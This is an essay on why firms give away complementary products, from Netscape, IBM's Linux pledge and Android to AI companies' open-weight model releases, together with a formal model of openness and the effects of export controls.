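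The same reasoning applies to a company that earns its money from advertising. Suppose a search company earns $40 a year from each person who uses its search engine on a phone. A rival that owns the phone's software could demand $25 of that to include the search engine. If the search company creates a free phone operating system that comes with its search engine, it keeps the $25.

The gain disappears if customers find it too hard to switch. If retraining staff costs 350 per server, businesses will keep paying 300 for the rival's system. Other manufacturers can also use the free system, and if competition holds the price of a machine at 750, the company earns only 50 more per machine than before and needs ten years to recover its 50 million. The strategy therefore suits a company whose own product is hard to copy. Spolsky thought Sun Microsystems had overlooked this. Sun sold computers and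 supported free software, but it also promoted Java, which let programs run on any manufacturer's computer and so made Sun's machines easier to replace.

IBM had already used this strategy and suffered from it. It built its personal computer from standard parts and published a detailed technical manual so that other firms would make cheap add-ons, but some firms copied the whole computer. Microsoft had kept the right to license the PC's operating system to anyone, and sold it to the copiers. As computers became cheap, demand for Microsoft's software grew.

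### Netscape publishes its browser

Netscape made Navigator, the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s. It also sold companies server software for running websites. Browsers and servers are complements, and Spolsky noted that Netscape had planned from the start to give away the browser and earn money on servers. It began charging for the browser only when it found that customers would pay.

Microsoft then started giving away its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. By estimates Microsoft itself used, Navigator's share of browser use fell from more than 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997. These figures come from the court's findings in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2006) later posted online.

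On 22 January 1998 Netscape made its browser free and promised to publish the next version's source code under a licence that would let anyone change it and pass it on. In the press release, reposted in Mitchell Baker's *Anyone remember this?* (2008), chief executive Jim Barksdale said that thousands of outside programmers could improve the browser and that "Netscape's core businesses benefit from the proliferation of the market-leading client software". Netscape gave up little income, because standalone browser sales had fallen from about 45% of its revenue to 13% in a year.

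Netscape's announcement did not mention Microsoft, but others thought Microsoft was the reason for the release. Eric Raymond, a programmer and open source advocate, wrote in an essay published by O'Reilly that Netscape mainly wanted to protect its server business, because Microsoft could change the web's technical standards to suit its own servers if Internet Explorer became dominant. Raymond's *Indirect Sale-Value Models* argues that publishing the code effectively denied Microsoft a browser monopoly.

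Spolsky had a similar theory but was less sure of it. Internet Explorer was already free, so Netscape could not undercut it. He called Netscape's code release "a preemptive move" to stop Microsoft from gaining a complete monopoly and then charging for web browsing in some other way, such as through the price of Windows. But he admitted that Netscape's managers may simply have gone along with whatever its programmers proposed.

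The release did not stop Netscape's decline. Netscape published the first code on 31 March 1998 (Netscape, 1998). A year later Jamie Zawinski, one of the project's leaders, resigned. He complained that few outside programmers had joined and that the project had not yet shipped even a test version, according to Chalmers. *Epilog* (2000) reports that it took two and a half years to produce a browser good enough for everyday use. For more than a year, anyone who wanted to build the program needed a licence for other software that was not free.

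By then the contest was largely over. The court found that Navigator's share had fallen to around 50% by late summer 1998 and predicted that it would be below 40% by January 2001. America Online (AOL) bought Netscape in 1999, according to O'Reilly's *The Mozilla Project*. Mozilla, the project that took over the code, later used it to build the Firefox browser, but too late to help Netscape's server business.

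Netscape seems to have thought price was its main problem. It pointed out that it had about 90% of the education market, where its browser was already free. But the court found that Microsoft had gained most of its share in other ways. Microsoft had stopped computer makers from removing the usual ways of opening Internet Explorer, given internet providers free licences and other valuable things to distribute it, and persuaded AOL to accept restrictive terms. Publishing Navigator's code did not change these arrangements.

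### IBM backs Linux

In December 2000 IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, said that the company would spend about $1 billion on Linux the following year. He said that Linux could "do for business applications what the Internet did for networking and communications" (Wilcox, 2000, *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*). *Readers Question IBM's Big Bet on Linux* (Webster, 2000) reports that he called the investment part of a bet that Linux could overtake Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses, in 2004.

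IBM earned its money from computers, consulting and business software such as databases. Merges argues that an operating system was only an input to these products, whereas for Microsoft it was the main asset. As long as Microsoft controlled the operating system, IBM would struggle to sell programs that ran on it. IBM had already tried selling a competing system, OS/2. Linux also let it draw on other people's work. The director of IBM's Linux centre told Computerworld that the company did not want to sell its own packaged version of Linux.

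The $1 billion paid for developing and marketing IBM's own Linux products and services as well as code for the public. Merges cites a January 2002 news report that IBM had already nearly recouped the money, which would be surprising if most of it had gone on code for everyone. In *Ok, Who Got the Billion Dollars?*, Webster (2005) sceptically asked where the money had gone, saying that little of it had reached the people behind other free programs that IBM relied on.

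Linux did well among businesses. Linux Pro Magazine's *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux* credits IBM's investment with bringing Linux into corporate server rooms, and reports that IBM later promised another $1 billion to adapt Linux to its Power servers. The second promise is better evidence that the first investment paid off for IBM than that it hurt Microsoft. A US appeals court observed in 2006 that many more people used Windows than Linux.

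### Why free code needs a licence

Merck could post a gene sequence and do nothing more, because the public copy stayed just as useful whatever anyone else did with it. But an operating system needs constant work, and each new piece has to fit the rest. If a company could sell an improved Linux without publishing its changes, customers might switch to that version, and IBM and the volunteers who wrote Linux would have helped build a competitor's product. Apple lawfully did something similar when it based Mac OS X on a version of Unix without copyleft, which let it charge for the result.

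Linux prevents this with a copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), which keeps changed versions open. In *Wallace v. International Business Machines Corporation* (reproduced on FindLaw), the appeals court noted that people may still charge for disks, manuals and technical support. Merges worried that such licences are agreements, which do not bind strangers the way a property right does. But the court said that anyone who tried to sell a changed version as their own product would infringe copyright, even if they had never accepted the licence.

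HapMap's organisers could drop their similar licence once they had published enough data, but Linux's contributors cannot do the same because Linux keeps changing.

Copyleft also reassured IBM's customers. If a business spends 500,000 rewriting its programs for an operating system that one company owns, that company can later raise its fees by almost 500,000 before the business would save money by rewriting them again. A customer that sees this coming may refuse to switch. IBM could not raise its fees this way with Linux, because the customer could take the same programs to another supplier, such as Red Hat. Merges saw this as the main difference from IBM's earlier systems. However, IBM still sold closed software that ran on top of Linux, and a customer could become dependent on that.

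### Promising not to sue

A copyright licence does not protect users against patents held by people who did not grant it, and it does not prevent other kinds of lawsuit. In March 2003 a software company, the SCO Group, sued IBM for $1 billion, claiming that IBM had copied SCO's Unix code into Linux. The next year a widely reported study suggested that Linux might infringe several hundred patents, some of them IBM's own. In August 2004 IBM promised not to use its patents against the core of Linux unless it had to defend itself.

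In January 2005 IBM extended the promise to cover the use of 500 listed patents in any open source software, according to Cover Pages' *IBM Proposes a Patent Commons for Royalty-Free Open Source Software Development* (2005). The pledge did not let companies like Microsoft use the patents in their closed software. IBM could withdraw it from anyone who sued over patents or other intellectual property in open source software. The open source lawyer Larry Rosen compared this to a country extending its nuclear shield to its allies.

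Critics doubted that IBM's gift meant much. The company held more than 40,000 patents, and Bruce Perens, a founder of the Open Source Initiative, asked whether software patents would remain a serious problem. Florian Mueller, who campaigned against software patents, called IBM hypocritical because it was also lobbying for a European law that many people expected to allow more of them.

In November 2005 IBM, Novell, Philips, Red Hat and Sony set up the Open Invention Network to acquire patents related to Linux. Anyone could use them for free after promising not to enforce their own patents against Linux. Each new member's promise removed a possible threat to Linux. IBM's pledge required no such promise from people who left open source alone.

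### Did the pledge bring in new companies?

Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, tested whether IBM's support led start-ups to release more open source products. They followed 2,054 young American software companies from 1999 to 2009 and used press releases to find each company's first open source product in each of 33 markets, such as databases or email. They found 242 such products from only 85 companies. They counted the pledged patents relevant to each market, giving more weight to patents with more claims.

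| New open source entries per market per year | 1999–2004 | 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Markets with the most pledged patents | 1.39 | 1.84 |
| Markets with the fewest | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The increase in the first row is not strong evidence on its own, since a change that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers therefore compared each market with itself over time and adjusted for its growth and its other patents. A 10% increase in pledged claims was associated with about 1.6% more entries. In markets where new software builds heavily on earlier inventions, the increase was 4–5.5%, compared with about 1% where it builds on them least. One would expect this pattern if the pledge helped by reducing the risk of lawsuits, because companies that build on more inventions could infringe more patents.

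IBM chose which patents to pledge, and it pledged the most in operating systems, file management and databases. If open source was about to grow in those markets anyway, the pledge would appear to have caused the growth. The researchers checked for this by looking at ordinary closed products, which the pledge did not protect, and found no significant increase. That helps to rule out a general boom in those markets, but not a growing interest in open source alone. The check was also limited because 45% of the closed-product announcements lacked the codes needed to assign them to a market.

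Entries also began to rise in 2003 and 2004, before the pledge. Wen and colleagues attribute this to IBM's response to the SCO lawsuit. IBM countersued, helped set up a legal defence fund and promised not to enforce its patents against Linux. They found no such effect in 2002. Their results are therefore better evidence about IBM's legal support as a whole than about the pledge of 500 patents alone.

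The study also gives some reason to doubt that IBM pledged only patents of little value. Later patents had cited the pledged ones an average of 11.0 times, about as often as IBM's other patents of the same type and age (10.3 times). But the pledged patents had slightly fewer claims, so they may have been easier to challenge.

### How Google kept control of Android

Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, so it benefits when more people can search from more phones. In November 2007, ten months after Apple unveiled the iPhone, Google announced Android, a free operating system for phones, and promised to spare phone makers the obstacles of proprietary software. Any manufacturer can use and change Android's published code, while Apple keeps the iPhone's system for its own phones. But Google bought the start-up behind Android in 2005, so the iPhone cannot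 have been the original reason for the project.

Android went on to run most of the world's smartphones. Apple kept exclusive control of its own system but did not become the only choice for people who wanted a modern smartphone. Google also had to defend phone makers against patent claims, much as IBM had defended Linux users. In a 2011 letter that Wen and colleagues quote, Google's chief executive, Larry Page, said that buying the phone maker Motorola and its patents would "better protect Android from anti-competitive threats from Microsoft, Apple and other companies". Google sold Motorola to Lenovo in 2014 but kept most of the patents.

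Most of Android's code has no copyleft, so manufacturers can make their own versions and keep the changes secret. But phone buyers also want apps, and Google kept its Play Store app store closed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes three kinds of contract that Google used to influence what manufacturers did with the free system.

| Contract | What Google offered | What Google asked for |
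|---|---|---|
| Distribution agreement | A licence for the Play Store | Google Search and the Chrome browser already installed |
| Anti-fragmentation agreement | Licences to install the Play Store and Google Search | No sales of devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved |
| Revenue share agreement | Part of Google's advertising revenue | No rival search service already installed on an agreed range of devices |

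Under Google's anti-fragmentation agreements, a manufacturer that wanted to sell even one model with an unapproved version of Android could lose the Play Store on all its phones. The code was free, but few large manufacturers could risk using it without Google's approval. IBM could not have imposed such terms on Linux users, because Linux was useful without anything comparable from IBM.

In 2018 the European Commission decided that the contracts formed a single strategy to protect Google's dominance in search and the advertising revenue that depended on it, and fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue share agreements and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal. It accepted that people tend to stick with apps already on their phones, and that Google had not shown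 that quality or users' preferences alone explained its success. It also agreed that the anti-fragmentation agreements could limit the market for other versions of Android. Google has no further appeal within the EU (The Next Web, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*, 2026).

The rulings are good evidence of what Google wanted from its contracts, but weaker evidence of why it released Android's code, since a company could publish code for one reason and later find ways to control how others use it.

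### Can a price of zero be illegal?

Daniel Wallace wanted to sell an operating system and argued that he couldn't compete with a free one. He sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell, claiming they had conspired to destroy competition through the GPL. A trial judge dismissed the case because Wallace was a would-be producer and not a consumer. In November 2006 the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected that reasoning but still ruled against him.

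Judge Frank Easterbrook explained that predatory pricing has three stages. A company sets prices too low for its competitors to survive, the competitors leave, and the company then raises prices to recover its losses. American law is concerned with the last stage, because customers benefit until then. The GPL keeps the price of Linux low permanently, so nobody could later charge monopoly prices for it.

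Wallace also called the licence a price-fixing agreement. Easterbrook answered that agreements on a maximum price usually help customers, and that the GPL helped people to create new products together. He added that an extra copy of a program costs nothing to make, so charging for each copy is justified only when the authors need the money to cover the cost of writing it. Linux's authors had covered that cost by donating their time. If Linux's quality suffered, people would pay for something better, as they already did when they bought Microsoft Office instead of using a free alternative. He concluded that "the GPL and open-source software have nothing to fear from the antitrust laws".

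This reasoning is weaker when a company earns its money from a complementary product. Suppose a server manufacturer spends 50 million a year on a free operating system until the rival that sold one gives up. The manufacturer can then earn an extra 80 million a year by raising the price of its servers, which more than recovers its losses even though the operating system is still free. Wallace did not make this argument, so the court did not have to answer it.

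The court's argument also depends on the price staying at zero. The GPL guarantees this for Linux, but a company that owns all the code in a program can close the next version, as Meta did when it released Muse Spark without weights. Not all Linux developers were donating their time, either. Merges cites a survey of 684 open source developers in which 40% said their employers paid them for the work. If one company pays for most of a free program and then loses interest, the program may decline after its competitors have gone.

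Easterbrook assumed that paid competitors would return if free software got worse. Returning may be difficult in markets where developers write programs for whichever system has the most users. The Microsoft trial court found that Navigator's falling share had made developers less interested in it. Wallace had not claimed that Linux had a large market share, and the court might have looked more closely at his claim if he had.

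In Canada a predatory pricing claim can succeed without proof that the company could recover its losses, according to The Litigator's *Is free software criminal?* (2007), although the article expressed doubt that open source threatened competition. In the Android case, the European courts objected to the conditions Google attached to the Play Store and its other apps, and didn't need to decide whether Google could give its operating system away.

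## Why do AI companies release model weights, and why do some stop?

In one week of October 2026, Meta published the weights of an older model, Muse Spark, and launched a stronger one, Muse Wonder, as its new top model without releasing its weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, gave security and performance as the reasons for withholding them. A company might make this choice to undercut its rivals, or simply to sell its best product and give away an old one.

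A company that releases a model to stop a rival from charging monopoly prices would probably be behind that rival, because a leader that publishes its best model gives away its lead. It would earn its money from something other than selling access to models, just as Google doesn't rely on selling Android, since the free model would otherwise reduce its own income. Its licence would bar rivals from using the model. It would also stop releasing models as it catches up, because it would then have a lead of its own to protect.

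The prediction about licences is the least certain. A rival with a better model has little use for a worse one, so a company that only wants to push prices down may do best to let everybody use its model. Restrictive terms are more informative when a rival could build on the release or earn money by hosting it.

### OpenAI closes, then partly reopens

OpenAI was founded partly to keep Google from controlling advanced AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", in an email made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. When the two men and others founded OpenAI that December, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).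 Donors paid for the research, so OpenAI had no sales that sharing its work could hurt.

RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* traces OpenAI's shift from publishing model weights to withholding them. OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-1 in 2018. In 2019 it delayed the release of GPT-2 by nine months, citing worries about spam and offensive output. It never published the weights of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and customers paid to use GPT-3 through an online interface.

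OpenAI became less open as it caught up with its rivals, and at least one of its founders had expected this before the company had anything to sell. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, partly because published work could help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous system. He thought that sharing everything was still right in the short term, at least "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. Private emails are better evidence of motive than a launch announcement, although OpenAI chose to publish this one in 2024 to defend itself against Musk.

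In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the industry with a free model, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. On 5 August, OpenAI released language model weights again, publishing its two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, an open source licence with few conditions. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing its weights.

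OpenAI gave away gpt-oss, which was worse than the models it sold, and a company behind its rivals could not have done the same. If gpt-oss hurt anyone, it was probably the other companies offering free models, since developers who wanted free weights now had less reason to choose DeepSeek's. A leading company can thus use a free model to draw developers away from the companies behind it. OpenAI may also just have wanted to attract customers who could not send their data to an outside company.

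### Meta's terms follow its income

Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody soon leaked the weights. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use without a fee, but the licence set limits that ordinary open source licences do not allow. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed Meta's permission to use it. The licence also banned using Llama's outputs to improve a competing language model.

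Very few companies had 700 million users. Google and Apple did, but OpenAI was well below the limit in 2023. The rule therefore restricted Meta's rivals in phones, advertising and social media more than the start-ups that sold the best models. The ban on training other models on Llama's outputs did restrict those start-ups, but Meta relaxed it in July 2024. Developers could then use the outputs this way if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

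That month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in a public letter, writing that Meta had to be sure "we're not locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem" (*Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is ‘necessary for a positive AI future’*). Apple's control over the iPhone had long limited what Meta could offer on the device. He also wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. In an excerpt on the site AI for Less Suffering, Zuckerberg promised that the new Llama models would be available on all the major clouds, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

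Zuckerberg reasoned like a customer for AI models. Meta needed good models for its own apps, much as Merck needed gene sequences, and would have trained them whether or not it published them. Meta lost little by publishing them, and outsiders might improve them for free.

Meta then began to delay or withhold its weights. RedMonk found that the time between Meta announcing a model and publishing its weights grew from zero days for Llama 2 to 96 days for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025).

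In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Llama had received a middling reception, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Muse Spark came fourth on an index that combines ten tests, scoring 52 against 57 for the joint leaders from Google and OpenAI, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta was thus catching up with its rivals when it withheld the weights. But Zuckerberg had warned of the change nine months earlier, when Meta was still well behind, so he may have been responding to what Meta planned to build and sell.

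In July 2026 Meta charged businesses for access to one of its AI models for the first time, according to Quartz (2026). Zuckerberg put the price at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that he called other laboratories' pricing "very extreme" and said it had "very high margins". Meta's model was closed. A company with enough advertising income can therefore undercut its rivals without releasing weights, so a release must offer something more than a low price, such as control for customers or help from outsiders.

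Meta returned to open weights in August. Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that it would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new laboratory was running. He argued that wide access to AI would keep any company or government from becoming too powerful. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", though advertising earned Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter. On the day the essay appeared, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small, 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as distilled from the larger Muse, meaning that Meta trained it on the larger model's outputs. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

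Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, about two months after Muse Spark 1.2 went on sale. Zuckerberg had called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" in his essay, so the delay let Meta gain much of that value before releasing the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company wants everyone to have access to the best models, but Meta's best model stayed closed.

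Under the new licence, developers can still adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. But unlike Llama's licence, it requires a company that sells the model as a hosted service to reach a separate agreement with Meta once the company's revenue passes $20 million over 12 months, according to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Meta welcomed hosts before it sold access to its own models, but required large hosts to negotiate once it began selling access and they became competitors.

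Meta's view of distillation changed too. Its 2023 licence barred other companies from training on Llama's outputs. In 2026, when Meta could learn from stronger models than its own, Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research. It published a strong model in December 2024 and another, R1, in January 2025. R1's licence lets anyone, including rivals, use, change or sell it, and DeepSeek expressly allowed people to distil it, which means training other models on its outputs. In a 2024 interview, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that a company's real protection was the knowledge its team built up. He also said that publishing was a matter of culture, and that it earned respect and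 attracted people.

Moonshot AI earns its money from its models, so it has less other income to fall back on. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and that, in the company's own tests, the model generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. RedMonk reports that Moonshot put K3 under a stricter licence than its predecessor, K2, and that K2's licence was not truly open source either. So Moonshot tightened its terms as it approached the leaders, but still published the weights.

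Alibaba is better placed to profit from a free model, because it rents out computers that customers can use to run the model. RedMonk groups it with Google as a company that develops models partly to bring customers to its cloud. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. Alibaba said the model performed as well as its American rivals' models.

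Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max private may be a return to its usual practice of giving away most of its models and selling the best, rather than a response to having caught up with rivals. It had also withheld the weights of earlier Max models, such as Qwen2.5-Max, when it was further behind. It made an exception for Qwen 3.8-Max, opening a small version under Apache 2.0 and a much larger one under terms that restrict commercial use.

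### Nvidia buys its way in

Nvidia makes most of the chips that run AI models, so it earns money whichever model people use. It already published its own Nemotron models, but in benchmark results Riley reports, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on a test of office tasks, compared with 61.8 for Muse Spark Open.

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was paying the start-up Poolside $6 billion to license its model-building technology, and hiring more than 100 of its engineers. Nvidia would also invest $1 billion in the company. It wanted an open-weight model that could compete with those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

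The simplest explanation is that models are a complement to chips. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst, told Global Times that more widespread models mean more demand for chips. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales after production costs, it would recover the $6 billion from about $8.6 billion in extra sales, a small part of what it sells in a year.

Nvidia also has a reason to worry about who controls the models. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, pointed out that the largest American AI companies build their own data centres and keep their models closed. Some also design their own chips. If a few such companies supplied everybody's AI, Nvidia would depend on a few powerful buyers. Another threat is free Chinese models that don't need its chips, such as Zhipu's GLM-5, which was trained entirely on Huawei's chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. A good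 free model that runs best on Nvidia's hardware would help against both threats.

Chen thought the effort was defensive and that Nvidia might lose interest once the pressure eased. His comments suited a newspaper that wanted to present Chinese models as the cause of the deal, but the point is plausible. Nvidia's licences don't keep rivals out, and it has little reason to close its models, because free models give people a reason to buy its chips.

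### How the predictions fare

| Release | Was the company behind? | Does it earn its money elsewhere? | Do its terms keep rivals out? | Did it close up as it caught up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–2019 | Yes, behind Google | No sales yet; donors paid | No | Yes, from GPT-3 |
| Meta, Llama and Muse | Yes, for most of the period | Yes, advertising | Partly; the limits changed with its business | Mostly, then reopened an older model |
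| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes at first, through its parent fund | No | No |
| Moonshot | Yes, but not by much with K3 | No | Partly; stricter since K3 | Tightened terms, still published |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes, cloud and online shopping | Only for some models | Unclear; it kept earlier top models too |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | No | No | No | It never opened its best model |
| Nvidia | Yes, in models | Yes, chips | No | No |

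Meta comes closest to meeting all the predictions, while gpt-oss meets none of them. Most of the companies were behind their competitors, but that is weak evidence that they released weights to deny rivals exclusive control. By Merges's reasoning, a company weighs the harm it expects from a rival's exclusivity against the cost of release, which can be very low. A company that needs a model for its own products anyway spends almost nothing extra to publish it, and one with the tenth-best model gives up little income because few people would pay for it.

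A company that is behind its rivals may publish its model weights even if it has no interest in hurting them. Suppose publishing a model would bring the company benefits worth 200 million, through easier hiring and free improvements, while selling exclusive access would earn only 50 million. The company would publish. If it then caught up and could earn 600 million by selling exclusive access to its next model, it would keep those weights private.

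### Other reasons to publish

A shortage of computers is a strong explanation for why Moonshot releases model weights. Three days after unveiling K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone. If a company can serve only one million of the three million customers who want its model, it loses no current sales when outside hosts serve the rest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Krywko that publishing weights lets a company use "all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022, which makes publishing weights more attractive, though Chan did not think the controls fully explained the companies' choices.

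The shortage of chips cannot explain why Meta released Llama. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* reports that Meta was spending $60–65 billion on AI infrastructure. If Moonshot released its weights mainly because it lacked chips, it should welcome other companies hosting its models, and release less once it has enough chips. The stricter licence for K3 fits this explanation a little less well, unless Moonshot wanted a share of the hosts' income.

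Sutskever, in his email, and Liang, in his interview, both cite recruitment as a reason for openness. Researchers want other people to see and use their work, and a company that cannot match its rivals' pay can offer this instead. If recruitment were the main motive, companies should publish their methods as well as their weights, because researchers become known through papers. According to AI Central, Meta published no paper on Muse Spark's design. By then it had been recruiting with pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million, so it may have had less need to attract researchers through openness.

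Customers also want weights for practical reasons. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' data to an outside company. AI Central notes that an owner of a closed model can change its price or withdraw it at 60 days' notice, and that Anthropic retired two models in June 2026, forcing customers who had built on them to switch. Publishing weights removes this risk for the current version, much as Linux's licence reassured IBM's customers. To reassure customers further, a company could promise to publish each successor, or any model it retires. Meta made no such binding promise with Llama.

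Belief in openness is the hardest motive to test, because companies state it whenever it suits them. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". A leader who acted on that belief alone would publish the best model even when it could earn a lot of money. Meta did publish its largest model in 2024, but it was not then selling access to any model, so it gave up little revenue. Its decision to withhold Muse Wonder is better evidence of its priorities. The belief that open models are dangerous is hard to test for the same reason. OpenAI gave safety reasons for closing its models, but closing them also gave it a product to sell.

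A company that published mainly to hurt a rival might, for example, time a release to follow the rival's price rise, or keep publishing even when it could earn more by selling. Internal documents would be stronger evidence of that motive. The case for OpenAI's early rivalry with Google rests on Altman's email, not on OpenAI's publication of code. For Meta, the public record shows that the company wanted cheap models and did not want to depend on other companies' platforms, and that it later wanted to sell its own models.

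Other companies have never seen a good reason to release their weights. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk concludes that open weights are "a tactic, not a business model". *Openness in AI and downstream governance* predicts that the tactic will last, arguing that openness is part of the competition for leadership in AI. On that view, Meta's reversals are unsurprising, because competing companies change tactics when their position changes.

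### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Xu and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out when a developer that cares only about its own profit should open or close an AI model. One company, the incumbent, sells access to an AI system, which a customer adapts for its own application. The incumbent first chooses whether to charge a high or a low fee and how open to be. Openness covers everything that helps outsiders adapt the system, including weights, documentation and tools. In a second period, another developer, the entrant, offers a competing system at a low fee.

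Openness makes the incumbent's system cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more in fees. But it also makes switching easier, because the customer can reuse the published tools with the entrant's system. Experience has the opposite effect. The more the customer has used the incumbent's system, the cheaper it is to continue with it. Let *Q* be the customer's use in the first period, *k* the strength of this learning effect and *η* the incumbent's openness. When both developers charge the same low fee in the second period, the customer stays if

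*kQ* ≥ *η*.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering.

- **Harvest:** it charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the customer leave in the second period.
- **Defend:** it charges the high fee and restricts openness just enough to keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** it charges the low fee, so that the customer uses the system more and learns more. It can then be more open than under Defend without losing the customer.

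Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with a customer that earns 5 from each unit of use, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and openness of between 0 and 1.5. Their formulas give these profits for the incumbent:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | **7.9** | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | **9.0** | 1.29 |

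When learning is weak, keeping the customer costs too much, so the incumbent opens its model fully and earns what it can now. When learning is somewhat stronger, the customer is worth keeping, so the incumbent makes its model much less open. When learning is stronger still, the customer's experience protects the incumbent, so it can open its model again. A company may therefore close its model and later reopen it without any change in its abilities or beliefs.

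A rule that forces full openness can backfire in this model. An incumbent that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer may then use the system less in the first period, despite the greater openness. With the numbers above, the rule makes society as a whole worse off only if *k* is in the narrow range between about 0.257 and about 0.267, the highest value the model allows. Otherwise the rule either helps or changes nothing.

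Alibaba comes closest to the model's incumbent, because it publishes weights and sells its own hosting. Meta fits less well, because it charged nothing for Llama, so it had no fees to harvest, and it had no paying customers to defend until July 2026. The model also assumes that the incumbent sets the price of using its system. Once a company publishes weights under a permissive licence, other hosts can offer the same AI model for less, which would make Harvest and Dominate less profitable than the table shows.

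The larger difference is that Xu and colleagues' developer starts with a customer and fears losing it, whereas a laggard usually has few customers and wants to take someone else's. In their model, the incumbent's openness always helps its competitor and so cannot be used against it. The laggard is more like the entrant, which always opens fully because the model ends before anyone could use the entrant's published work against it. The entrant does harm the incumbent, which has to cut its fee from 2.5 to 0.5 in the second period to have any chance of keeping the customer. A laggard that released a free AI model to hurt a leader would be hoping for that price cut, but Xu and colleagues' main model assumes that the entrant is cheap without explaining why.

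## What do governments gain from open-weight models?

On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models. It had previously restricted chips but never a leading model itself, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*. It later removed the controls.

The next day the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, treats all three announcements as responses to the American decision. Large models take much longer than a day to train,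 so the decision can explain at most the announcements' timing and advertising.

### How a free model weakens a threat

A government that can cut foreigners off from the best models can ask for something in return for access. In a made-up example, a foreign bank gains 100 a year from an American closed model and has nothing to replace it with, so it would accept almost any condition that cost it less than 100 a year. If the bank could download a Chinese model worth 80 a year to it, losing the American model would cost it only 20, and it would refuse any condition that cost more. Having the Chinese model available limits what the American government can demand, even if the bank never uses it.

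The free model has to stay close to the best one to limit the harm from a cut-off. If the American model improves until it is worth 200 to the bank while the Chinese one is still worth 80, the bank loses 120 in a cut-off, more than it would have lost before the Chinese model existed. A country whose closed models trail the leader's has little control over access to give up, so it loses less by publishing than the leader would.

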